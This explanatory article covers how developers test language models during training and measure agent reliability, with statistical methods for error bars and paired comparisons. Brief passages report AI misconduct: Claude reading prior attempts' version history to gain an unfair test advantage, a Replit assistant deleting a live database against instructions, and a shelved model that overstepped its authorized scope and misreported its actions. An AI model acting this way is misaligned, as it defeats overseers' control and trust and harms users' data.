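# Measuring whether an AI model is improving at reasoning and whether agents built on it are reliable

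## What developers test during training, and why

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and research institutes spend weeks or months training such a model, and they test it throughout to find out whether the latest version solves harder problems than the one before it. Increasingly, they also test whether the model can do a job, such as repairing software or handling a customer's refund, without somebody checking every step. The result is usually a percentage, and a good deal of money and computing time depends on whether it went up.

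### The stages of training

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens from web pages, papers and computer code. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers call the size of the remaining error the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed many facts and patterns but only continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant.

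Fine-tuning gives it that practice. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers or problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems itself, and an algorithm makes the behavior that scores well more likely. The score can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. This kind of training has produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers typically alternate between training the model with these techniques and testing it until it meets their specifications.

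The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they test them during training, so the best-documented cases come from smaller, open projects such as Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their larger reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 specialized chips. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days. The other nine were split among supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, the team trained four versions side by side for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights). It then spent roughly another 12 hours, about a quarter of the stage, evaluating the versions, merging them and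 confirming a choice.

Developers can run these tests during training because the training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. They can load a checkpoint and test it like a finished model. They can also give successive checkpoints the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) and plot the score against training time.

A model can't open a file or issue a refund by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is code that gives it instructions, tools and often some form of memory. The scaffold includes a list of the available tools in the model's input. When the model's output contains a request to use one, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop runs until the model ends the task or hits a limit. A model working in such a loop is an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,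 a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together.

### One test from start to finish

The same guide outlines a coding task that shows the whole sequence. The agent has to fix a security flaw that lets someone get past the login by leaving the password field empty.

The harness, the software that runs the test, first sets up a clean copy of the faulty code in an isolated environment so that the model can't see earlier attempts. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history those attempts had left behind. The harness then sends the model a prompt with a description of the bug, the instructions and the list of tools.

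The model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, and less probable tokens have a better chance of being chosen. The chosen token joins the text, and the process repeats. Some tests use temperature zero to avoid this randomness, but Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, notes in the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that reasoning models need a temperature above zero to get their best scores. The same checkpoint can therefore produce different text each time it tries the same task, and may succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

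In this case the agent might open the login code, change a line, run the existing tests, read an error message and try again. The harness records every message, action and tool result in a log called the trajectory.

The grader determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is mainly two small tests, one that submits an empty password and one that submits no value at all. The repaired software must reject both. A second language model can also grade the quality of the code against written criteria, and for some tasks only a person can judge. Where possible, the grader should check what the agent did and ignore what it reported. For example, if an agent books flights, the grader should look for a reservation in the airline's database rather than rely on the agent's confirmation message.

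A pass counts as one and a fail as zero. The harness repeats the procedure for every task in the benchmark, averages the results and sends the score to a dashboard, where it becomes one point on the curve for that training run. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, stores each result with the configuration that produced it. It prints a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) beside each score and can compare two checkpoints question by question.

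Tests early in pretraining are simpler because a half-trained base model cannot follow instructions. The guidebook by Open Evals, a team at Hugging Face, explains that the harness can give the model a question and several possible answers, then check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. This involves no sampling and no trajectory.

### What a score decides

Developers use most scores to make small, frequent decisions about whether to keep a change to the training recipe. The usual method is an ablation, in which they train a model with the change, often a small model or a short run, and compare its scores with those of a baseline without it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building its small model SmolLM3, gives the rule as "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." The team applied this rule somewhat loosely when deciding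 how much computer code to include in the training data. Earlier research had recommended 25%, on the grounds that code also improves reasoning in ordinary language. When the team tried this, scores on English benchmarks dropped significantly. At 10% code, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted a model that could program.

Developers also use tests to decide whether to stop a run, a rarer and more expensive decision. Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. After two days and about one trillion tokens, its loss was falling smoothly and its benchmark scores were rising, but too slowly. The team had kept checkpoints from its previous model, which had little more than half as many weights, and that model had scored higher at the same point in training. The cause was a bug in how the software set the starting weights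 when it split the model across two chips. Hugging Face restarted from the beginning, reasoning that it would otherwise pay almost twice as much for a model no better than the last one. The loss curve didn't show the problem, so the team could find it only by testing checkpoints and comparing the scores with those of the older model.

Developers also use scores to choose between checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues split Olmo 3's training into two parallel runs partway through, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to decide on the final version. Lambert describes choosing which checkpoint to release as another training decision that developers base on benchmark scores.

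The last decision is whether to release the model. In August 2026, after running internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorized and one on reporting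 the actions it had taken.

### Capability and reliability

OpenAI based its August decision on findings that raised concern about a model's capability, which is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. It based its September decision on findings that raised concern about whether a model would behave as it should while doing its work. This second concern is about reliability, which is how dependably a model completes tasks and how much damage it does when it fails.

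An average score mostly reflects capability, and it can hide large differences in reliability. Imagine two customer-service agents facing ten kinds of refund request. Agent A handles six kinds correctly every time and gets the other four wrong every time. Agent B has a 60% chance of handling any request correctly on each attempt. Both score 60%. A company could use agent A by sending the four difficult kinds of request to its staff. With agent B, it would have to check every refund, since any of them could be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes average accuracy because it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

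Repeated attempts bring the difference out, and developers use three measures for them. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (with a caret in place of the @) is the probability that all k attempts succeed, both again averaged over the tasks. For the two refund agents and three attempts, supposing that each of agent B's attempts is independent of the others, the figures are:

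| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 94% | 22% |

Agent B scores far better on one measure and far worse on the other. The job determines which measure matters. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run three proposed fixes and keep the one that works. For an agent that deals with customers, Anthropic recommends pass^k, because users expect the agent to work every time.

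None of the three measures reflects how bad a failure is. A badly formatted answer and a deleted database both count as zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. They divide reliability into four parts: an agent should behave the same way when it repeats a task, cope with small changes in wording or surroundings, give some warning of when it is likely to fail, and keep the harm small when it does. A more capable model does not automatically improve on any of these, so each needs its own test.

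Developers often use separate tests to measure improvement and reliability. Some tests are deliberately hard, and a new agent fails most of them, which leaves room to measure progress. Others cover things the agent already does, so its score should stay close to 100%. A drop suggests a regression, meaning a real loss of ability or reliability from one version to the next. As agents improve, tasks move from the first group to the second. Anthropic describes this as a change from asking "Can we do this at all?" to asking "Can we still do this reliably?"

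### Two checkpoints, two points apart

Most of the difficulties in this kind of measurement appear in an ordinary case. Suppose a team has a checkpoint that solves 315 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, or 63%. The team changes the reinforcement learning data, trains again from the same starting point, and tests the new checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and settings and one attempt per task. The new checkpoint solves 325, or 65%, and the team has to decide whether it is better.

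If the team concludes that the new checkpoint is better, it will keep the new data, and every later experiment will build on that choice. But the only evidence is a net gain of ten tasks. The new checkpoint may have solved ten more and lost none, or it may have gained 60 and lost 50, which gives the same 65% but is much weaker evidence of steady improvement. With a temperature above zero, the old checkpoint might also have reached 325 on a second run. Even if the gain is real, the team would know only that the new checkpoint does better on these 500 tasks, in this scaffold, at the first attempt. It would not yet know whether the model reasons better, or whether an agent built on it will handle the same refund correctly twice.

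## How much of a score difference is chance

The new checkpoint's ten extra tasks could come from better training data or from luck, and statistics can show how large a gap luck alone tends to produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the method for language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a far larger pool, much as a pollster treats a thousand voters. The observed score is an estimate of the average score the model would get on the whole pool. A different 500 tasks from the same pool would have given a slightly higher or lower estimate.

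The pool of tasks is imaginary, since people write or collect benchmark tasks and tend to pick ones that a program can grade. Assuming that the tasks were drawn from such a pool still lets a team ask whether its conclusion would hold on a new set of similar tasks. The assumption doesn't help with tasks of another kind.

### The error in a single score

Suppose the model solves a share p of the pool. A randomly chosen task then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the mean score is p. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The distance is 1 − p for a pass and p for a fail, so the variance is

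p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For n independent tasks the variances add up to np(1 − p). The benchmark score is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root puts the result back into the units of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, we use the observed score in its place. The standard error for the old checkpoint is √(0.63 × 0.37/500) = 0.0216, or about 2.2 percentage points. For the new one it is 2.1 points.

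By the central limit theorem, averages over many independent tasks follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. So the 95% confidence interval for the new checkpoint runs from 60.8% to 69.2%, and the old checkpoint's 63% is well inside it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under the square root.

This formula holds only for pass/fail scores. When graders give partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n. Miller notes that Meta also used the pass/fail formula for fractional scores in its Llama 3 report, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

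### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

A score varies because some tasks are harder than others and because the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Write x for the model's probability of solving one particular task. The variance then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of x across tasks + average of x(1 − x)

The two refund agents from the previous section are the extreme cases. For agent A, x is 1 for six kinds of request and 0 for the other four, so the variance between tasks is 0.24 and the variance within a task is zero. For agent B, x is 0.6 for all ten kinds, so the whole variance of 0.24 comes from chance within a task. With one attempt at each task, both agents' scores have the same standard error.

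Repeated attempts separate them. If the harness runs every task K times and averages the results, the chance part shrinks to 1/K of its size and the part that comes from differences between tasks stays as it was. Four attempts per task would halve agent B's standard error and do nothing for agent A's. Miller works through a case in between, in which the probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Differences between tasks then contribute a variance of 1/12, and chance contributes 1/6. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, this gives:

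| Attempts per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 |

One attempt at each of 2,000 tasks would take about as much computing as four attempts at each of 500, and would bring the standard error down to 1.1 points. New tasks are a better use of computing than repeated attempts when a team can get them, but good ones are expensive. Lawyers and law students labeled the 510 contracts in the benchmark CUAD at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

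Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the chance in a model's answers. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance for a single attempt at the normal temperature, but now repeated attempts can't reduce any of it. The team would also be testing behavior that its users may never see. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, it is better to use the probability the model gives to the right answer as the score, which removes the chance within a question without changing the model's behavior.

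Whether differences between tasks should count as uncertainty in a score depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider pool. A team that checks for regressions on its own list of tasks may care only about that list, in which case the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. A team that wants to know if its model has become better at coding needs to estimate accuracy on the pool. According to *New Report*, a summary of the work by NIST, the US standards institute, the usual standard error is valid for the pool but too large for the fixed set, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the pool.

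The summary also shows that equal scores can come with different mixtures of the two kinds of variation. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and their performance varied more between questions. Extra attempts at each question would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

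### Questions that come in groups

The standard error above assumes that the tasks are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several questions at once. If 500 tasks came in 100 groups of five, the worst case would be a model that always solved either all five tasks in a group or none. The benchmark would then give only as much information as 100 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 4.8 points instead of 2.2.

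Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two deviations from the average score. The product is positive when the model did better than average on both or worse than average on both. The correction adds up these products and includes them in the variance:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of the products)/n²

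The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out, which leaves the ordinary standard error.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by about 10%. Coding benchmarks raise the same concern when many tasks come from the same software project. Repeated attempts at a task also form a group. Four attempts at each of 500 tasks are not 2,000 independent results, so the analyst should average the attempts for each task before calculating anything else.

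### Comparing the two checkpoints

If the team had only the two percentages, it would combine their standard errors as if the checkpoints had taken separate tests. Variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.16² + 2.13²), or about 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the 2-point gap runs from −3.9 to +7.9 points.

This calculation wastes information, because both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. A hard task drags down both scores and has little effect on the gap. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the two results task by task and working only with the differences. Suppose the records for the 500 tasks look like this:

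| | Old checkpoint solves it | Old checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint solves it | 280 | 45 |
| New checkpoint fails | 35 | 140 |

The difference is zero for the 420 tasks on which the checkpoints agree, +1 for 45 tasks and −1 for 35. The mean difference is 10/500, or 2 points, as before. The variance of the differences is 80/500 − 0.02², or 0.1596, and the standard error is √(0.1596/500), about 1.8 points. The 95% interval now runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points, which is much narrower but still includes zero.

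Treating each of the 80 disagreements as a coin toss gives the same answer without a bell curve. If the checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A fair coin tossed 80 times splits at least as unevenly as 45 to 35 about 31% of the time. The new checkpoint would have had to win about 50 of the 80 for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

The interval includes small declines as well as improvements of up to 5.5 points, so the evidence neither shows a gain nor rules one out. If the new checkpoint had gained ten tasks and lost none, the standard error would have been 0.6 points and the gain would have been clear. If it had gained 60 and lost 50, the standard error would have been 2.1 points.

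The benefit of pairing grows with the correlation between the two sets of results, which is about 0.65 in the example. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on popular benchmarks, so pairing usually makes a comparison noticeably more precise. It requires no data beyond the results for each question.

### How many tasks a two-point gain needs

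A team can work out before running a test whether the test could settle the matter. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. By convention, researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller gives the required number of tasks as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and v is the variance of the task-by-task differences between the two models' scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If each model attempts each task K times, v equals the variance across tasks of the true difference between the models, plus the sum of the two models' chance variances divided by K.

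For the two checkpoints, v is about 0.16 and δ is 0.02, so the team needs about 3,100 tasks. With 500 tasks, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is about 5 points. A real two-point gain would give a significant result only about one time in five. Because the measured gap must exceed 3.5 points to be significant, the team would overestimate the two-point gain whenever it detected it.

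More attempts at the same 500 tasks might not be enough to detect a two-point gain. Even unlimited attempts would give 80% power only if random variation between attempts at the same task accounted for roughly five-sixths of the variance in the score differences. Two checkpoints from nearly identical training runs could conceivably come close to that, and a team can check by running each of them several times. In Miller's example of a 198-question benchmark, the size of the widely used science test GPQA Diamond, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a three-point difference takes 969.

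Developers make too many small decisions to collect 3,100 tasks for each one, and they don't always need that many. If the new data really adds two points, the new checkpoint will outscore the old one on 500 tasks about 87% of the time. That may be good enough for a change that takes little effort and that the team can undo later. But a higher score on 500 tasks is weak evidence for a public claim of improvement, and it is weaker still when the team has picked the best of many checkpoints, because the top score is partly due to luck.

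### Small tests

The bell curve is an approximation that works less well for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to Miller's reliance on it because many of the benchmarks that now matter are small. AIME, a mathematics competition, has 15 problems per exam, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. Developers also divide large benchmarks into small categories and report a score for each. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 2025 and found that only a few benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used across companies.

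Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated results, whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the approximation's 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

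The failure is easiest to see near the ends of the scale. A model that solves 20 out of 20 tasks has a standard error of zero by the usual formula, as if a perfect score on a short test left no doubt. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the result:

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
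| 27 of 30 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 325 of 500 | 60.8% to 69.2% | 60.7% to 69.1% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact method, calculated from the probability of each number of passes rather than from a bell curve. It guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 83% to 100%. Fisher's exact test is the equivalent for comparing two models, and it is also usually more conservative than necessary.

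Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for most purposes. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. After S passes in N tasks, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. To compare two models, the analyst draws many values from each model's distribution and subtracts one set from the other. This also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't. That probability is about 75% for the two checkpoints if the pairing is ignored. The same approach extends to paired results and to questions in groups. In the simulations with grouped questions, even clustered standard errors produced intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups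 reached the right coverage.

More recent simulations support the warning but not all of the advice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score on 15 to 100 tasks and also warns against the bootstrap. But for paired comparisons, Arawjo found that the simpler Bonett–Price method had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian one, which deteriorated beyond about 125 tasks. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of tasks, then applies nearly the usual formula.

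None of this changes the conclusion about the two checkpoints, since the Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points, the same as before. The choice of method matters when a test has a few dozen tasks, when a score is close to 0 or 100%, or when two models disagree on only a handful of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no cut-off, and there is little need for one because the better methods take only a few lines of code. Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a fairly mild error, since it means a false alarm about one time in 13 instead of one in 20. The larger problem with 100 tasks is that even a correct interval around a score of 63% extends more than 9 points in each direction.

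### What an error bar leaves out

A standard error measures only the variation included in its calculation. If the answer key is wrong or the training data contained the questions, adding tasks of the same sort will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this problem for benchmarks judged by a language model. When judges compared two answers side by side, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type was 7.0 points. A developer who always put the new model's answer first could therefore report a narrow interval around a gain that came entirely from the order. When judges instead scored each answer from 0 to 5, part of the error came from individual judges favoring particular systems. Only more judges or a better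 scoring method can reduce that part, no matter how many questions the test has.

High agreement between the judge and human graders is weak protection against false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, the risk of a false positive for several common measures of agreement was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect." Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random subset of the answers, use their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and correct both the score and its interval.

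A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 50,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement between the checkpoints, a gap of 0.4 points would be significant. Whether that gap justifies a new data pipeline depends on the pipeline's cost and the gap's effect on users. The new checkpoint also failed 35 tasks that the old one solved. If most of those involved the same kind of repair, the model would have become worse for users who depend on that repair, even if the overall score had clearly risen.

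### How often developers report uncertainty

Published results often omit the information needed for any of these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that their papers rarely included statistical tests. Arawjo puts the share at 16%. Anand's 2026 audit, which sampled from 628 papers, looked at papers that use a language model as judge to compare systems. Between 46% and 67% of them reported some form of uncertainty, depending on how the audit classified the papers, but no more than about one in five said whether the evaluation had run more than once.

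There is less evidence about model releases. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on three models given versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labeled confidence intervals, but the reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 did not. For the 2026 essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo informally reviewed recent charts from AI companies and research groups. Many had no error bars, and most of the others showed one standard error in each direction, often without a label. The one exception Arawjo found was a chart by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A one-standard-error bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval.

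A paired comparison of two systems requires each system's result on every question, so two separate scores aren't enough, even with good error bars. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) looked for these per-question results in research on diagnosing software failures. None of the 21 papers whose published files could be checked provided them for every method and dataset in its main comparison.

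New benchmarks still vary widely in how they report uncertainty. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, states that it reports no intervals or significance tests and that small gaps in its rankings should be given less weight than large ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, gives a 95% interval for every score in its main results. It separately reports how much scores change when the same model retakes the test.

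## What repeating the same test shows

A team can also measure the effect of chance directly by running the same checkpoint on the same test again. The overall score usually changes a little, but results on individual tasks vary much more. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding scaffold with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. The scores were between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. A typical run therefore missed almost half of those tasks.

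### Why the answers differ

One source of variation is random sampling, since a long answer at any temperature above zero involves thousands of random draws. Answers still differ at temperature zero, where there are no draws, because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

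Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the changing order to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the rounding in an answer. The paper disputes the common explanation that the order changes because GPUs, the chips that run the models, split the work among parallel threads that finish at unpredictable times. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

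The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

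Hardware also affects scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings. The exam has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point.

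Such small errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one of the team's examples, "know" was more likely than "have" in one setting (49.75% to 43.91%), and "have" was more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%). Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced the share of MATH500 problems where the text differed at all from over 90% to 2.2%, but took roughly twice the memory and time.

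Engineers have since made exact repetition more practical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of additions so that the main matrix multiplications give identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Engineers can then replay a failure exactly when debugging. The score still depends partly on luck, however, because the software repeats whichever way a near tie happened to fall. The next checkpoint has slightly different weights, so its near ties will fall differently.

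The agent's environment also adds variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list several sources of it, including slow or unstable responses from outside services, limits on the number of requests, and the harness's rules for retries and timeouts. The prompt can also change unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs.

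An agent can be inconsistent even in a stable environment. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. Its harness resets the software to the same state before every run, but one agent's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1.

### From one word to a different solution

Every token a model produces becomes part of the input for later tokens. In an agent, a different token can also lead to a different command, which brings back different information. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by comparing repeated trajectories token by token.

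In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, loops over the pages of a long list. Both runs used a temperature of zero and produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run then guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

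Most runs split even sooner. For DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median split came at the fifth token at its recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of the trajectory.

### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason and colleagues then measured how much these differences affect a score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks graded by unit tests. They ran Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE and the larger Devstral-2 each in two scaffolds, a minimal one they had written (nano-agent) and a fuller one that DeepSWE's developers had used to train it (R2E-Gym). They tested every combination at the model's recommended temperature and at zero, for a total of 12 configurations. Ten runs of each configuration produced 60,000 trajectories.

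In every configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Half of the configurations show the pattern:

| Agent | Temperature | Mean score | Range of ten runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% | 1.0 |
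| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 31.6% to 37.0% | 1.5 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 17.0% to 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% to 65.0% | 1.1 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6% to 66.6% | 1.6 |

Setting the temperature to zero, which a team might do to get more stable scores, did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. It also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

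With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by two points or more about a third of the time. The gap between the 63% and 65% checkpoints is therefore no larger than the gap often seen between two runs of one checkpoint. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

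These agents solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and scores near 50% can vary the most by chance. An agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a run-to-run standard deviation above about 1 point.

Agents' results can be much less stable on unfamiliar work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the instructions, the time allowed, the underlying model and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs and not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations. Averaging five runs cuts the variance from repetition to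 a fifth, which raises the share due to differences between configurations to 81%.

### Best case and worst case

Repeated runs also give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The 37.4-point difference between the last two is the expected share of tasks on which five attempts would include both successes and failures. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, all three figures would have been 34.4%. The agent was between these extremes. It could do some tasks dependably, others only sometimes, and many not at all.

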